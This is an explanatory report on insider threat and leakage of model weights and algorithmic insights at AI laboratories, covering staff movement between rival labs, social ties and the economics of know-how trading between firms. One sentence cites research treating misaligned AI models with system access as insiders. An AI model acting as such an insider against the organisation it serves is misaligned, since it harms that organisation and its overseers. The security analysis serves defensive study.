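# Insider threat and information leakage in AI research organisations

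## What counts as an insider threat in an AI laboratory, and what is there to leak?

Insider threat is the risk that people with legitimate access to an organisation harm it, deliberately or accidentally. In companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the harm is mostly the loss of information. These companies spend heavily to learn how to build better models. Their researchers often move from one company to another, and many share friends, houses and social events. A remark over dinner can help someone at another company past a dead end, but it can also give a competitor or a foreign government information that took a year to find.

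### Insiders, careless and otherwise

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises, such as an employee or contractor. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a page of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes anyone who had such access in the past. This matters for research work because engineers keep their knowledge when they leave. The definition doesn't require bad intent, and CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* says an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

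Leakage is any unauthorised movement of information out of an organisation, and theft is deliberate leakage. A person with authorised access can still leak information. For example, an engineer may be allowed to read a document but not to send it to a friend at another company.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, uses an invented company to show how a secret can get out. One of the company's teams has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, a researcher on another team, asks about it, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Chen downloads it to a laptop. Both were careless but meant the company no harm, and nobody now knows how many copies exist. A manipulated insider at the same company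 might give an outsider the password to that channel by answering a spear-phishing message, a fraudulent email written for a particular target. A malicious insider might be an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service to collect the recipe and pass it on.

Official definitions tend to group careless insiders with manipulated ones. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US association, lists both phishing scams and accidental public disclosures as examples of the unintentional insider threat. The two call for somewhat different defences, because someone trying to manipulate an employee can try again with a better story. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "insider" to AI models with authorised access to an organisation's systems, but the insiders discussed here are people.

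### What a laboratory holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on them because they combine the results of the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for training, but needs enough computing power and must know the model's architecture, meaning the structure it had before training began. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture.

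An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge, written down or only remembered, that materially improves AI systems. Some insights concern the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way to filter training text. Others apply after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve them. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not count general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

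Some of what researchers know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that they have not written down. An experienced engineer may sense when a training run is about to go wrong, or remember which promising ideas failed and why.

Training data is less exclusive. According to the 2024 report, developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. The method of choosing and cleaning the data, which counts as an algorithmic insight, can be worth more to a rival than the raw text.

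Laboratories also have plans and records of their own progress, which can be sensitive even when they amount to a few numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text at the end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. He wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own curve, and wrote that laboratories rarely share this kind of data (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Finally, laboratories hold customer information, such as account details, contracts and the text users type in. Here an AI company has much the same duties and problems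 as any other software company.

### Six properties of an insight

Insights vary too much for a single protection rule to make much sense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe each insight by six properties. Its size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect, while its transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it.

One compact example comes from the history of scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it. Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws in January 2020, and developers concluded that extra computing power should go mainly into larger models. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model named Chinchilla, that the same computing power achieves more in a smaller model trained on more text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress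 (v2)* treats the earlier preference for larger models as the one real mistake in settings that developers otherwise kept close to the best values. A laboratory that noticed the mistake early could have kept it secret. The table compares that secret with a large one, a company's training pipeline, which is the complete software that turns raw data into a trained model.

| Property | Question | The Chinchilla correction, as a secret | A company's own training pipeline |
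|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information is it? | One sentence | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | Everyone who plans a large training run | Many engineers, though most need only a part |
| Medium | Where does it live? | Heads, planning documents, slides for managers | Code, configuration files, and the tacit knowledge of those who run it |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it? | Partly: a smaller model tends to answer faster and cost less to run | Hardly: a model's answers tell little about the code behind it |
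| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | Yes, for most large language models | Only in part: it fits one company's chips, data and tools |
| Shelf life | How long does the advantage last? | At most 26 months, the time until publication | Varies: parts go out of date as hardware and methods change |

In most rows, the compact secret is harder to keep, and it would also have been extremely valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

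The same insight often exists in several forms at once. A training recipe can exist as code, in an internal document and in someone's memory, and each form can be stolen in a different way. For this reason the RAND team did not try to prescribe a separate safeguard for each type of insight. RAND drew its six properties from a literature scan and the judgement of twenty experts, whom it consulted in and around a workshop in May 2025. The properties are a way of sorting secrets, and no formula combines them into a score.

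### Why a limit on outgoing data protects weights but not ideas

The size property deserves some arithmetic. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and store each in two bytes:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

A useful trick may take 1,000 characters to write down, or roughly 1,000 bytes. The weights are therefore about two billion times larger.

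Suppose that the company lets at most one gigabyte a day leave the servers that store the weights. Smuggling out the whole file would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A thief could compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, but would still need 500 days. A description of the trick, at 1,000 characters, would use one millionth of a single day's allowance, and a person could bypass the network by reading it aloud in little more than a minute.

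A cap on the volume of outgoing data would not protect the training pipeline either. Fifty thousand lines of code at 40 characters each come to 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the weights. That is far too much to memorise and pass on in conversation, but small enough to copy without reaching the cap. A company has to rely instead on controlling who can open the code and monitoring who copies it.

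Weights are also easier to defend because most people who use a model need only its answers, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that returns answers and never releases the file. RAND made this point in 2024, and added that the architecture is much harder to guard because it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". A company cannot put an idea behind such an interface, because researchers have to understand it to work with it. However, two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a cap on network traffic helps protect weights only if nobody can walk up to the servers and copy or remove a disk.

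### What a thief can do with an insight

A stolen weight file can be used immediately, but a stolen training recipe would be almost useless to most individuals, because carrying it out requires computing power, data and engineering talent.

Some techniques make this dependence stronger because they are useful only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. In the example, the design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A small team that stole such a design and tested it in a small run might well conclude that it was useless.

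For a thief with the resources to train models, an insight can be more valuable than a weight file, because newer models will overtake the stolen one, while a better training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an adversary who had learned the core technique before its publication would have gained a lasting advantage in making models usable, though no model to run.

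The Chinese company DeepSeek used good ideas to make up for some of its shortage of chips, but it already had a great many chips and the staff to use them. The RAND report describes no theft in this case. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power, at least partly through algorithmic innovation. However, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

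A thief usually needs a laboratory to benefit from a stolen insight, with two exceptions. A thief without one can sell the insight to someone who has the resources to use it. A small team could also use a stolen technique to improve a model whose weights are already public, because techniques applied after the main training run are often cheap.

### How much algorithmic progress is worth

By the usual estimate, which the RAND report also uses, the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, each year, which people usually round to threefold. If nothing else differed, a company with a year's lead in methods could do for $100 million what would cost a rival nearly $300 million.

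That figure leaves out much of what laboratories now do because it mainly covers pretraining, as *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out. This analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also counts later training stages. It estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. The method tracks the models that use the least computing power at each level, so it is a better guide to how fast followers can catch up than to how fast the leaders move.

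Secrets also lose their value sooner when the field progresses faster. A trick that cuts the necessary computing power to a third gives a laboratory a year's lead if the whole field improves threefold a year, under five months if it improves sixteenfold, and about three months if it improves sixtyfold. These lead times assume that rivals keep improving at the general rate without the trick. They suggest that a laboratory gains most by protecting its newest insights, and that strict protection for old ones soon stops being worth the effort.

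The best current evidence comes from inside Anthropic. According to Kaplan's December account, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

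The same account gives an idea of how much models can improve after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the rise mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Someone who had stolen only the pretraining recipe would have missed the improvement. This is a company's description of its own work, though. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so the scores do not isolate the value of ideas.

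OpenAI's figures also suggest faster progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss curve alone cannot show how much of this acceleration comes from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

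### Five levels of adversary

How much protection an insight needs also depends on who wants it. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", and its 2026 successor uses the same levels. Each level describes the rough size of a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
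| 2 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or industrial spies; also insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group, in a routine operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The 2026 report matches each level with one of five insight security levels, which set out the protection likely to defeat that attacker.

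RAND groups insiders with third-level outside attackers, who have a team of ten and a million dollars, because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures themselves only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher has neither the team nor the money, but already has access that the outside attackers would spend most of their money trying to get. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service combines that access with the money and patience of a fourth- or fifth-level attacker, and a laboratory that has prepared only for the disgruntled researcher may be badly unprepared for that employee.

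## How closely are the staff of rival AI companies connected?

Many researchers at competing AI laboratories know one another because they used to work together. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example, and people have moved between the two companies since. These moves are fairly well documented, but there is less evidence about friendships, shared houses and parties, and most of it comes from journalists.

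### Moves between companies

In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. In August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to launch a start-up.

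Some people go back to a former employer. Barret Zoph left the start-up Thinking Machines in January, rejoined OpenAI and was leaving again by June, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly returned to OpenAI later that summer. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

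Two firms have tried to count such moves. Zeki Data, a British company whose figures Nolan reports, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining. In the table, the retention figures are SignalFire's and the rest are Zeki's.

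| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. The retention figures also concern people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so they mostly predate the bidding war of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta named 11 recruits to its new superintelligence laboratory that summer, five of them from OpenAI, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

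If people leave at a steady rate, keeping 67% of recruits for two years means losing about 18% a year, because 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67. Anthropic's 80% retention means losing about 11% a year. SignalFire (2026) puts yearly turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, although that figure includes long-serving staff, who are probably less likely to leave than recent recruits. On these numbers, turnover at the laboratories is not extraordinary. More notably, 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three competitors, Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%).

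The number of hires for each departure depends heavily on how fast a company is growing, so it is not a reliable measure of loyalty. Fast growth also means that many staff are recent arrivals. A company that grows by 152% in a year goes from 100 people to 252, so at least 60% of its staff have been there for less than a year. At OpenAI's rate of growth, the share is about half. Most of these newcomers presumably still know people at the place they left, whether that was a rival, a university or a large technology company. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, for instance.

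SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Neither SignalFire nor Nolan gives the number of people who moved between any two laboratories, so the larger ratio could mean that about eleven people left DeepMind for Anthropic or that several hundred did. Even when most moves are in one direction, they connect both laboratories, because the people who move have former colleagues at the one they left.

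A few departures can create many of these connections. Zeki counted 29 named authors on the paper behind AlphaFold2, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind. If all 29 knew one another, they formed 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs of colleagues. The 13 who left and the 16 who stayed form 13 × 16 = 208 of those pairs, so just over half now have one person inside DeepMind and one outside. The real number of connections to rivals is probably lower, since people on a large paper don't all know each other well and not everyone who left went to a competitor.

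### Conferences, houses and parties

People who have never worked for the same company may know each other from conferences, where companies also look for recruits. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* used data on 150,000 computer scientists to compare authors who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference with similar authors who had papers rejected. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The companies are therefore hiring from the same fairly small pool of authors, although the comparison doesn't measure how much those authors talk to one another.

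The evidence on shared houses is much thinner. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that rival researchers had lived in the same group houses in San Francisco, where they discussed papers that might hold clues to the next breakthrough. The article, quoted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, was about Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to recruit leading researchers to Meta. Many of them were happy to meet him, and in private they compared gossip and tried to work out Meta's chances of winning the AI race. By this account, rival researchers who lived together talked about work, but papers are usually public, and the Journal did not say that the gossip took place in the houses.

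There is more reporting on parties and meetups, but it is older and mostly concerns founders of small start-ups. Mission Local reported that in autumn 2023 a founder in San Francisco could choose from about half a dozen AI events every day. One founder, Jeff Wang, learned at a coffee-shop gathering that some companies were training language models for as little as $1 per million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. Someone in a bar told him not to bother with GPT-4's programming interface yet because it was too slow. Wang thought the news would have reported such things late or not at all.

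*AI Techies!*, a Noahpinion blog post from the same period, describes the group houses, shared workspaces and costume parties of a scene that numbered "perhaps a few thousand people". It includes a secondhand story about a house that tried to admit only AI researchers and founders who had already sold a company. The plan failed because too few people met the conditions and were also young enough to want to live in a group house.

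AI researchers belong to several overlapping communities. The journalist Viola Zhou spent six months among Chinese AI researchers in Silicon Valley and briefly lived with some of them in a house that had once been Zuckerberg's, according to Longreads (2026). Five people lived there when she visited, including one working on an AI start-up and another on something related to investment. Other circles have formed around a shared former employer or around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A common language makes it easier to become friends, as a common university does, but neither is evidence that a person would leak anything.

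AI safety researchers have more organised ways of meeting. MATS, a training programme for newcomers to the field, has had mentors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its trainees go on to jobs at many organisations. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, brings together people from several organisations that work on safety. Both exist partly so that people with different employers can exchange ideas.

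Private chat groups may matter more than any of these places, since people can use them every day and from anywhere. They are also the hardest to study, because outsiders cannot see them. The evidence on social ties in general is mostly journalism and anecdote, and it focuses heavily on San Francisco. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many laboratory employees live with, date or regularly message someone at a rival, or how many of them went to the same universities, or to have measured how often they discuss work when they meet. A survey of how often they discuss work would be difficult to trust, because the people who talk most freely would have the most reason not to answer.

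### Organising across companies

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The others came from smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines and from other technology companies. Within days the total reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

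The letter had more than a thousand signatures on the day it was published, or one for every 18 people in Zeki's count of researchers and engineers. Recruiters and salespeople, whom Zeki leaves out, also signed. There were so many signatures on the first day that the organisers had probably passed the text around inside several competing companies beforehand. However, people could sign without knowing any other signatories, and nearly half of the signatories worked at one company. The letter is good evidence that employees can organise across companies, but weak evidence of how many friends they have at rival companies.

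Earlier in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google. The signatories accused the government of trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". They made their position public so that employees of competing companies would know each other's views on a live negotiation.

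### Why acquaintances spread news further than close friends

News can spread widely in a network like this even if most people tell only a few others. Granovetter (1973) argues in *The Strength of Weak Ties* that acquaintances do more than close friends to carry news from one group to another. He defines the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange.

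Suppose Ana is close friends with both Ben and Chloe. Ben and Chloe will probably meet, because each spends a lot of time with Ana. They will probably get on, because close friends tend to be similar. Close friends therefore tend to form cliques in which everyone knows everyone else. If Ana tells a rumour to her close friends and they tell theirs, many people hear it two or three times, and it may never leave the clique.

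Granovetter calls a tie a bridge if it is the only path between two people in a network. If Ana and Ben are both friends with Chloe, their own friendship is not a bridge, because news can also pass between them through her. A close friendship can be a bridge only if neither friend has any other close friends, which is rare. Nearly all bridges are therefore weak ties, although most weak ties are not bridges. In a large network there is usually another path, but it may be too long for news to get through.

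The evidence for the first half of this argument was fairly good even in 1973. Granovetter cites an analysis of 651 social network maps. In 90% of them, two people shared a close friend without having a tie to each other less often than chance would predict. The evidence on how news spreads was weaker, because researchers had almost never tried to trace a rumour from person to person.

Rough arithmetic shows why this matters in a small field. If every researcher had 50 professional acquaintances and none of these circles overlapped, a piece of news could reach 50 people in one step, about 2,500 in two and about 125,000 in three. Nobody has counted the people with real experience of training leading models, but a few thousand is a plausible guess, and Zeki's broader count is only 20,900. Two or three retellings could therefore reach almost everyone. In practice, circles overlap and people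 don't repeat everything they hear, so news would need more steps and would miss some people. If it were shared only within a closed group of 50 friends, it would never reach anyone else.

Housemates and former teammates are often close friends who work for different companies, so news can pass from one company to another without going through acquaintances. Close friends also trust each other more, so a researcher who would never mention a failed training run to an acquaintance might well complain about it to a housemate. Acquaintances probably matter most for news that people feel free to repeat, such as who is about to resign, while anything more sensitive is more likely to pass between close friends.

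## Why do engineers at rival firms tell each other secrets?

Engineers with a technical problem often can't look up the answer, because much of what firms know about their own processes is never published. They can work out a solution themselves, which takes time and money, or ask someone who has already found one, often at a competitor. Know-how trading is the informal exchange of proprietary technical knowledge between employees of different firms, in which the person who helps expects help in return. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel (1988) documented the practice among American steelmakers and proposed a simple model of when it is worthwhile.

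### The steel minimills

All ten steel minimill companies that von Hippel studied traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Minimills melt scrap in an electric furnace instead of making steel from ore. The United States had about 40 minimill companies at the time, and many of them competed with their neighbours. Von Hippel chose the four largest and picked six others at random. He interviewed plant managers and other managers who knew the production process, mostly by telephone, and asked whether their firm had developed know-how that competitors would want, whether it traded any, and what it held back.

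Von Hippel also asked interviewees at each firm whether they knew of a firm that behaved differently. Some named Quanex, a Houston company, which he added as the eleventh firm. Quanex did not trade know-how and allowed no visits to its plant. Its managers said that they had nothing to learn from the minimills, which some of the other firms disputed, and that their real competitors were makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal. Because von Hippel included Quanex for being unusual, the proportion of firms that traded, ten out of eleven, is not an estimate of how common trading was. Ten firms is also a small sample, and he could not check what managers told him about their trades.

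Besides giving hints over the telephone, some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

The information could also be worth a lot. One firm, which was generally open, managed for several years to keep secret a small change to its rolling process that let it make a shape no other minimill could produce. This earned it an extra $140 a ton. For comparison, a ton of wire rod cost a minimill about $284 to make in 1981. The firm apparently lost its advantage when production staff explained the change to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

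A trade usually starts long before anyone needs help, when engineers meet at conferences and remember who seemed to know what. When one of them, say Maria, runs into a problem, she calls Tom, who works for a competitor. Tom refuses if the answer seems vital to his own company. If it is useful but not crucial, and Maria seems likely to know things he may need one day, he helps her and may even run a simulation for her on his company's computer. A manager at Bayou Steel told von Hippel that the amount exchanged "depends on what the other guy knows". Tom can judge Maria's expertise from how subtle her questions are, and she can judge his by trying out the answer. Maria now owes a favour to Tom, or to someone he sends to her. Nobody keeps a record of these favours, but people feel strongly obliged to return them.

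Whether such a trade counts as leakage depends on the employer's approval. Top managers at the minimills usually knew about the trading, approved of it and set general guidelines, so an engineer who followed them was not leaking. In pilot interviews that von Hippel and his students held in other industries, trading seemed widespread in aerospace and among makers of waferboard, a wood panel, but rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators. In some of the industries where engineers traded, they were more secretive than at the minimills, and their managers did not necessarily know.

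### A model of when trading pays

Von Hippel treats a trade of know-how as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating, although both do better if both cooperate. Two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks, and the two pieces are equally valuable. A firm earns R from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and an extra ΔR if it keeps that know-how to itself.

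If both firms share, each has both pieces of know-how and earns 2R. If both keep quiet, each earns R + ΔR from its own piece. A firm that accepts its rival's know-how and gives nothing back earns R + ΔR from its own piece and R from the rival's, while the rival earns only R. The table gives the results for R = 10 and two values of ΔR.

| What happens | Firm's payoff | If ΔR = 4 | If ΔR = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
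| It withholds and the rival shares (t) | 2R + ΔR | 24 | 35 |
| Both share (r) | 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Both withhold (p) | R + ΔR | 14 | 25 |
| It shares and the rival withholds (s) | R | 10 | 10 |

In a single exchange, withholding earns a firm ΔR more than sharing, whatever the other firm does. If the firms deal repeatedly and ΔR is small, sharing can earn more. With ΔR = 4, two firms that keep sharing earn 20 each per exchange, compared with 14 if both withhold and an average of 17 if they take turns cheating each other. With ΔR = 15, they earn 25 each if both withhold and only 20 if both share, so they have no reason to start sharing.

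The dividing line is R = ΔR. A prisoner's dilemma requires that t > r > p > s and that 2r > t + s, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns. Two of these inequalities, t > r and p > s, hold whenever exclusivity is worth anything at all. The others reduce to the same condition:

r > p means 2R > R + ΔR, so R > ΔR

2r > t + s means 4R > 3R + ΔR, so R > ΔR

Von Hippel does not calculate how long a relationship has to last, but this can be worked out using the theory of repeated games. Suppose one refusal ends the exchange for good. With ΔR = 4, a firm that withholds gains 4 now and loses 20 − 14 = 6 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always w, the firm can expect w/(1 − w) later rounds, so sharing pays when 6w/(1 − w) > 4, or w > 0.4. The general condition is w > ΔR/R, so firms trading more valuable secrets must be surer that they will deal with each other again.

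Most proprietary know-how is less valuable than it sounds. Von Hippel describes an aerospace engineer who was struggling to make a part precisely enough from a new composite material. A colleague at a rival firm had solved the problem by experimenting with moulds and temperatures, and explained how. Without that help, the engineer's firm could have kept scrapping many parts, or the engineer could have found the answer independently. The firm would have lost some time and money, but its rival would have gained little advantage by keeping the method secret.

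Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely. When an important government contract was coming up, they stopped trading anything that might affect who won, and after the award they traded the same know-how again. The model explains this change because an engineer who needs a solution before the bid is due may not have time to develop it, so ΔR rises for a few months and then falls. At the other extreme, electricity and gas utilities that serve different regions share extensively because they have no competitive advantage to lose.

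These examples fit the model, but von Hippel did not measure R or ΔR in any of them. He inferred their rough size from the circumstances, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

### Do employees trade in their employer's interest?

Tom may misjudge what is vital, or want to please Maria. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested whether managers' decisions followed their firms' interests. In 1987 he sent questionnaires to 477 technical managers at American specialty steel and minimill companies, and received 294 usable replies from 103 firms. He asked half of the managers about the last time in the past year that they had given technical information to someone at another steel firm, and the other half about the last time they had refused. He could then compare 119 transfers with 85 refusals.

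Exchange was common. Schrader found that 83% of all the managers had given information at least once during the year, and that 61% considered colleagues at other steel firms an important source. This seems to conflict with Quanex's account of secrecy among specialty steel producers, but Schrader's figures combine those producers with the minimills.

The best predictor of whether a manager helped was how he expected his decision to affect the other person's willingness to help him later. Managers were also more likely to help people with technical expertise and people who could easily have found the answer elsewhere. They were less likely to help direct competitors or to give away information important to their own firm. Even so, 35 of the 119 transfers (about 29%) probably went to competitors.

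Some of those 35 may have been harmless, depending on what the information was about. Steel firms competed on quality, price and service, but their prices did not closely follow their production costs. A tip that made a bearing last longer might therefore raise a competitor's profits without winning it any customers. Better steel could win customers, so a tip that improved a competitor's steel was more dangerous.

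Friendship had no significant effect on the decision to share information. Schrader suggests that it matters before that decision, because people find it easier to ask friends for help than strangers. If the same is true of AI researchers, friendships between people at different laboratories may spread information mainly by leading to more requests.

The results support the idea that these managers traded sensibly, but they rely on the managers' own judgement of how important the information was. Someone who has given away something valuable may prefer to remember it as unimportant. When Schrader asked managers for an example of a request they had refused, about a third of those who had received requests had not refused any. Perhaps nobody had asked them for anything vital, or perhaps they weren't very selective.

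Managers whose firms took part in the exchange rated their firms' success at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 among managers of other firms. This is weak evidence that trading information makes firms successful, since successful firms are also more attractive trading partners.

### Telling everyone

Firms sometimes give know-how to the whole industry. Robert Allen's *Collective invention* (1983) describes how iron companies in England's Cleveland district did this between 1850 and 1875. A company that built a new blast furnace disclosed its design and performance, and the next company used that experience to build a better one. Average furnace height rose from 50 to 80 feet and the temperature of the air blast from 600°F to 1,400°F, which greatly reduced the fuel needed. Nobody understood the chemistry and physics well enough to predict how a new design would perform. Osterloh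 and Rota (2005) explain in *Open Source Software Development* that sharing let each firm learn from many more experiments than it could afford to run.

Secrets were also hard to keep, because engineers moved between firms and took their experience with them. Many of the owners had iron ore mines nearby, and better furnaces throughout the district made their ore more valuable. The consulting engineers who designed the furnaces had a personal motive, since publicity helped them build their reputations and find work, according to Nuvolari's *Open source software development*.

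Know-how traders keep their information from people who have nothing to offer in return, whereas in collective invention, firms make it available even to those that have not yet entered the industry. Von Hippel suspected that the Cleveland companies had been trading know-how. They might have published it only after it lost its trading value, and the written records would not show what they had withheld.

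Bessen and Nuvolari (2017), in *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents*, offer another reason why open sharing need not destroy profits. If a yard of cloth costs 10 cents to weave by hand and 6 cents on a power loom, handweavers keep the price near 10 cents while the new mills are too few to supply the whole market. A mill that finds a way to weave for 5 cents then earns a profit of about 5 cents a yard, whether or not it tells the other mills. Once power looms have replaced handweaving, competition between the mills pushes the price towards 6 cents, and the mill can profit from its improvement only if the others do not have it.

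In American cotton weaving, sharing largely gave way to patenting as the technology matured. Mechanics and mill owners shared many loom improvements in the 1810s and 1820s, when too few people knew how to build and run the machines. By 1833 power looms had completely replaced handweaving of coarse cloth, and inventors patented all the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s. Something similar happened at the Homebrew Computer Club, founded at Stanford University in 1975, where Steve Wozniak passed round the blueprints of his first Apple computer so that others could copy it. Osterloh and Rota recount that members stopped coming once they had companies with secrets to protect.

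### Applying the model to AI laboratories

There seems to be no comparable study of AI laboratories, so what follows is inferred from the model rather than observed. Much of what their engineers know probably resembles the aerospace engineer's moulding trick. If a training run keeps crashing on a new type of chip, a competent team will eventually fix it, and a tip from a rival saves a week. Here R is probably larger than ΔR. ΔR is likely to be larger for a new training method that cuts costs substantially and that rivals would not soon find for themselves.

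A race between laboratories could move more know-how into the second category. ΔR can be treated as the extra return from exclusivity each month, multiplied by the number of months before rivals find the same thing. If R is 10 and exclusivity is worth 2 a month, trading can be worthwhile for anything that rivals would discover within five months. If a race raises the monthly value to 5, the limit falls to two months. Rapid progress makes trading more attractive, because rivals find things sooner. It is therefore uncertain whether a race would increase or reduce trading of minor techniques, but it should make laboratories more protective of insights that are hard to rediscover.

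The aerospace firms could also go back to trading secrets after each contract. AI laboratories are always preparing another model, so they may never have a quiet period when secrets are safe to trade.

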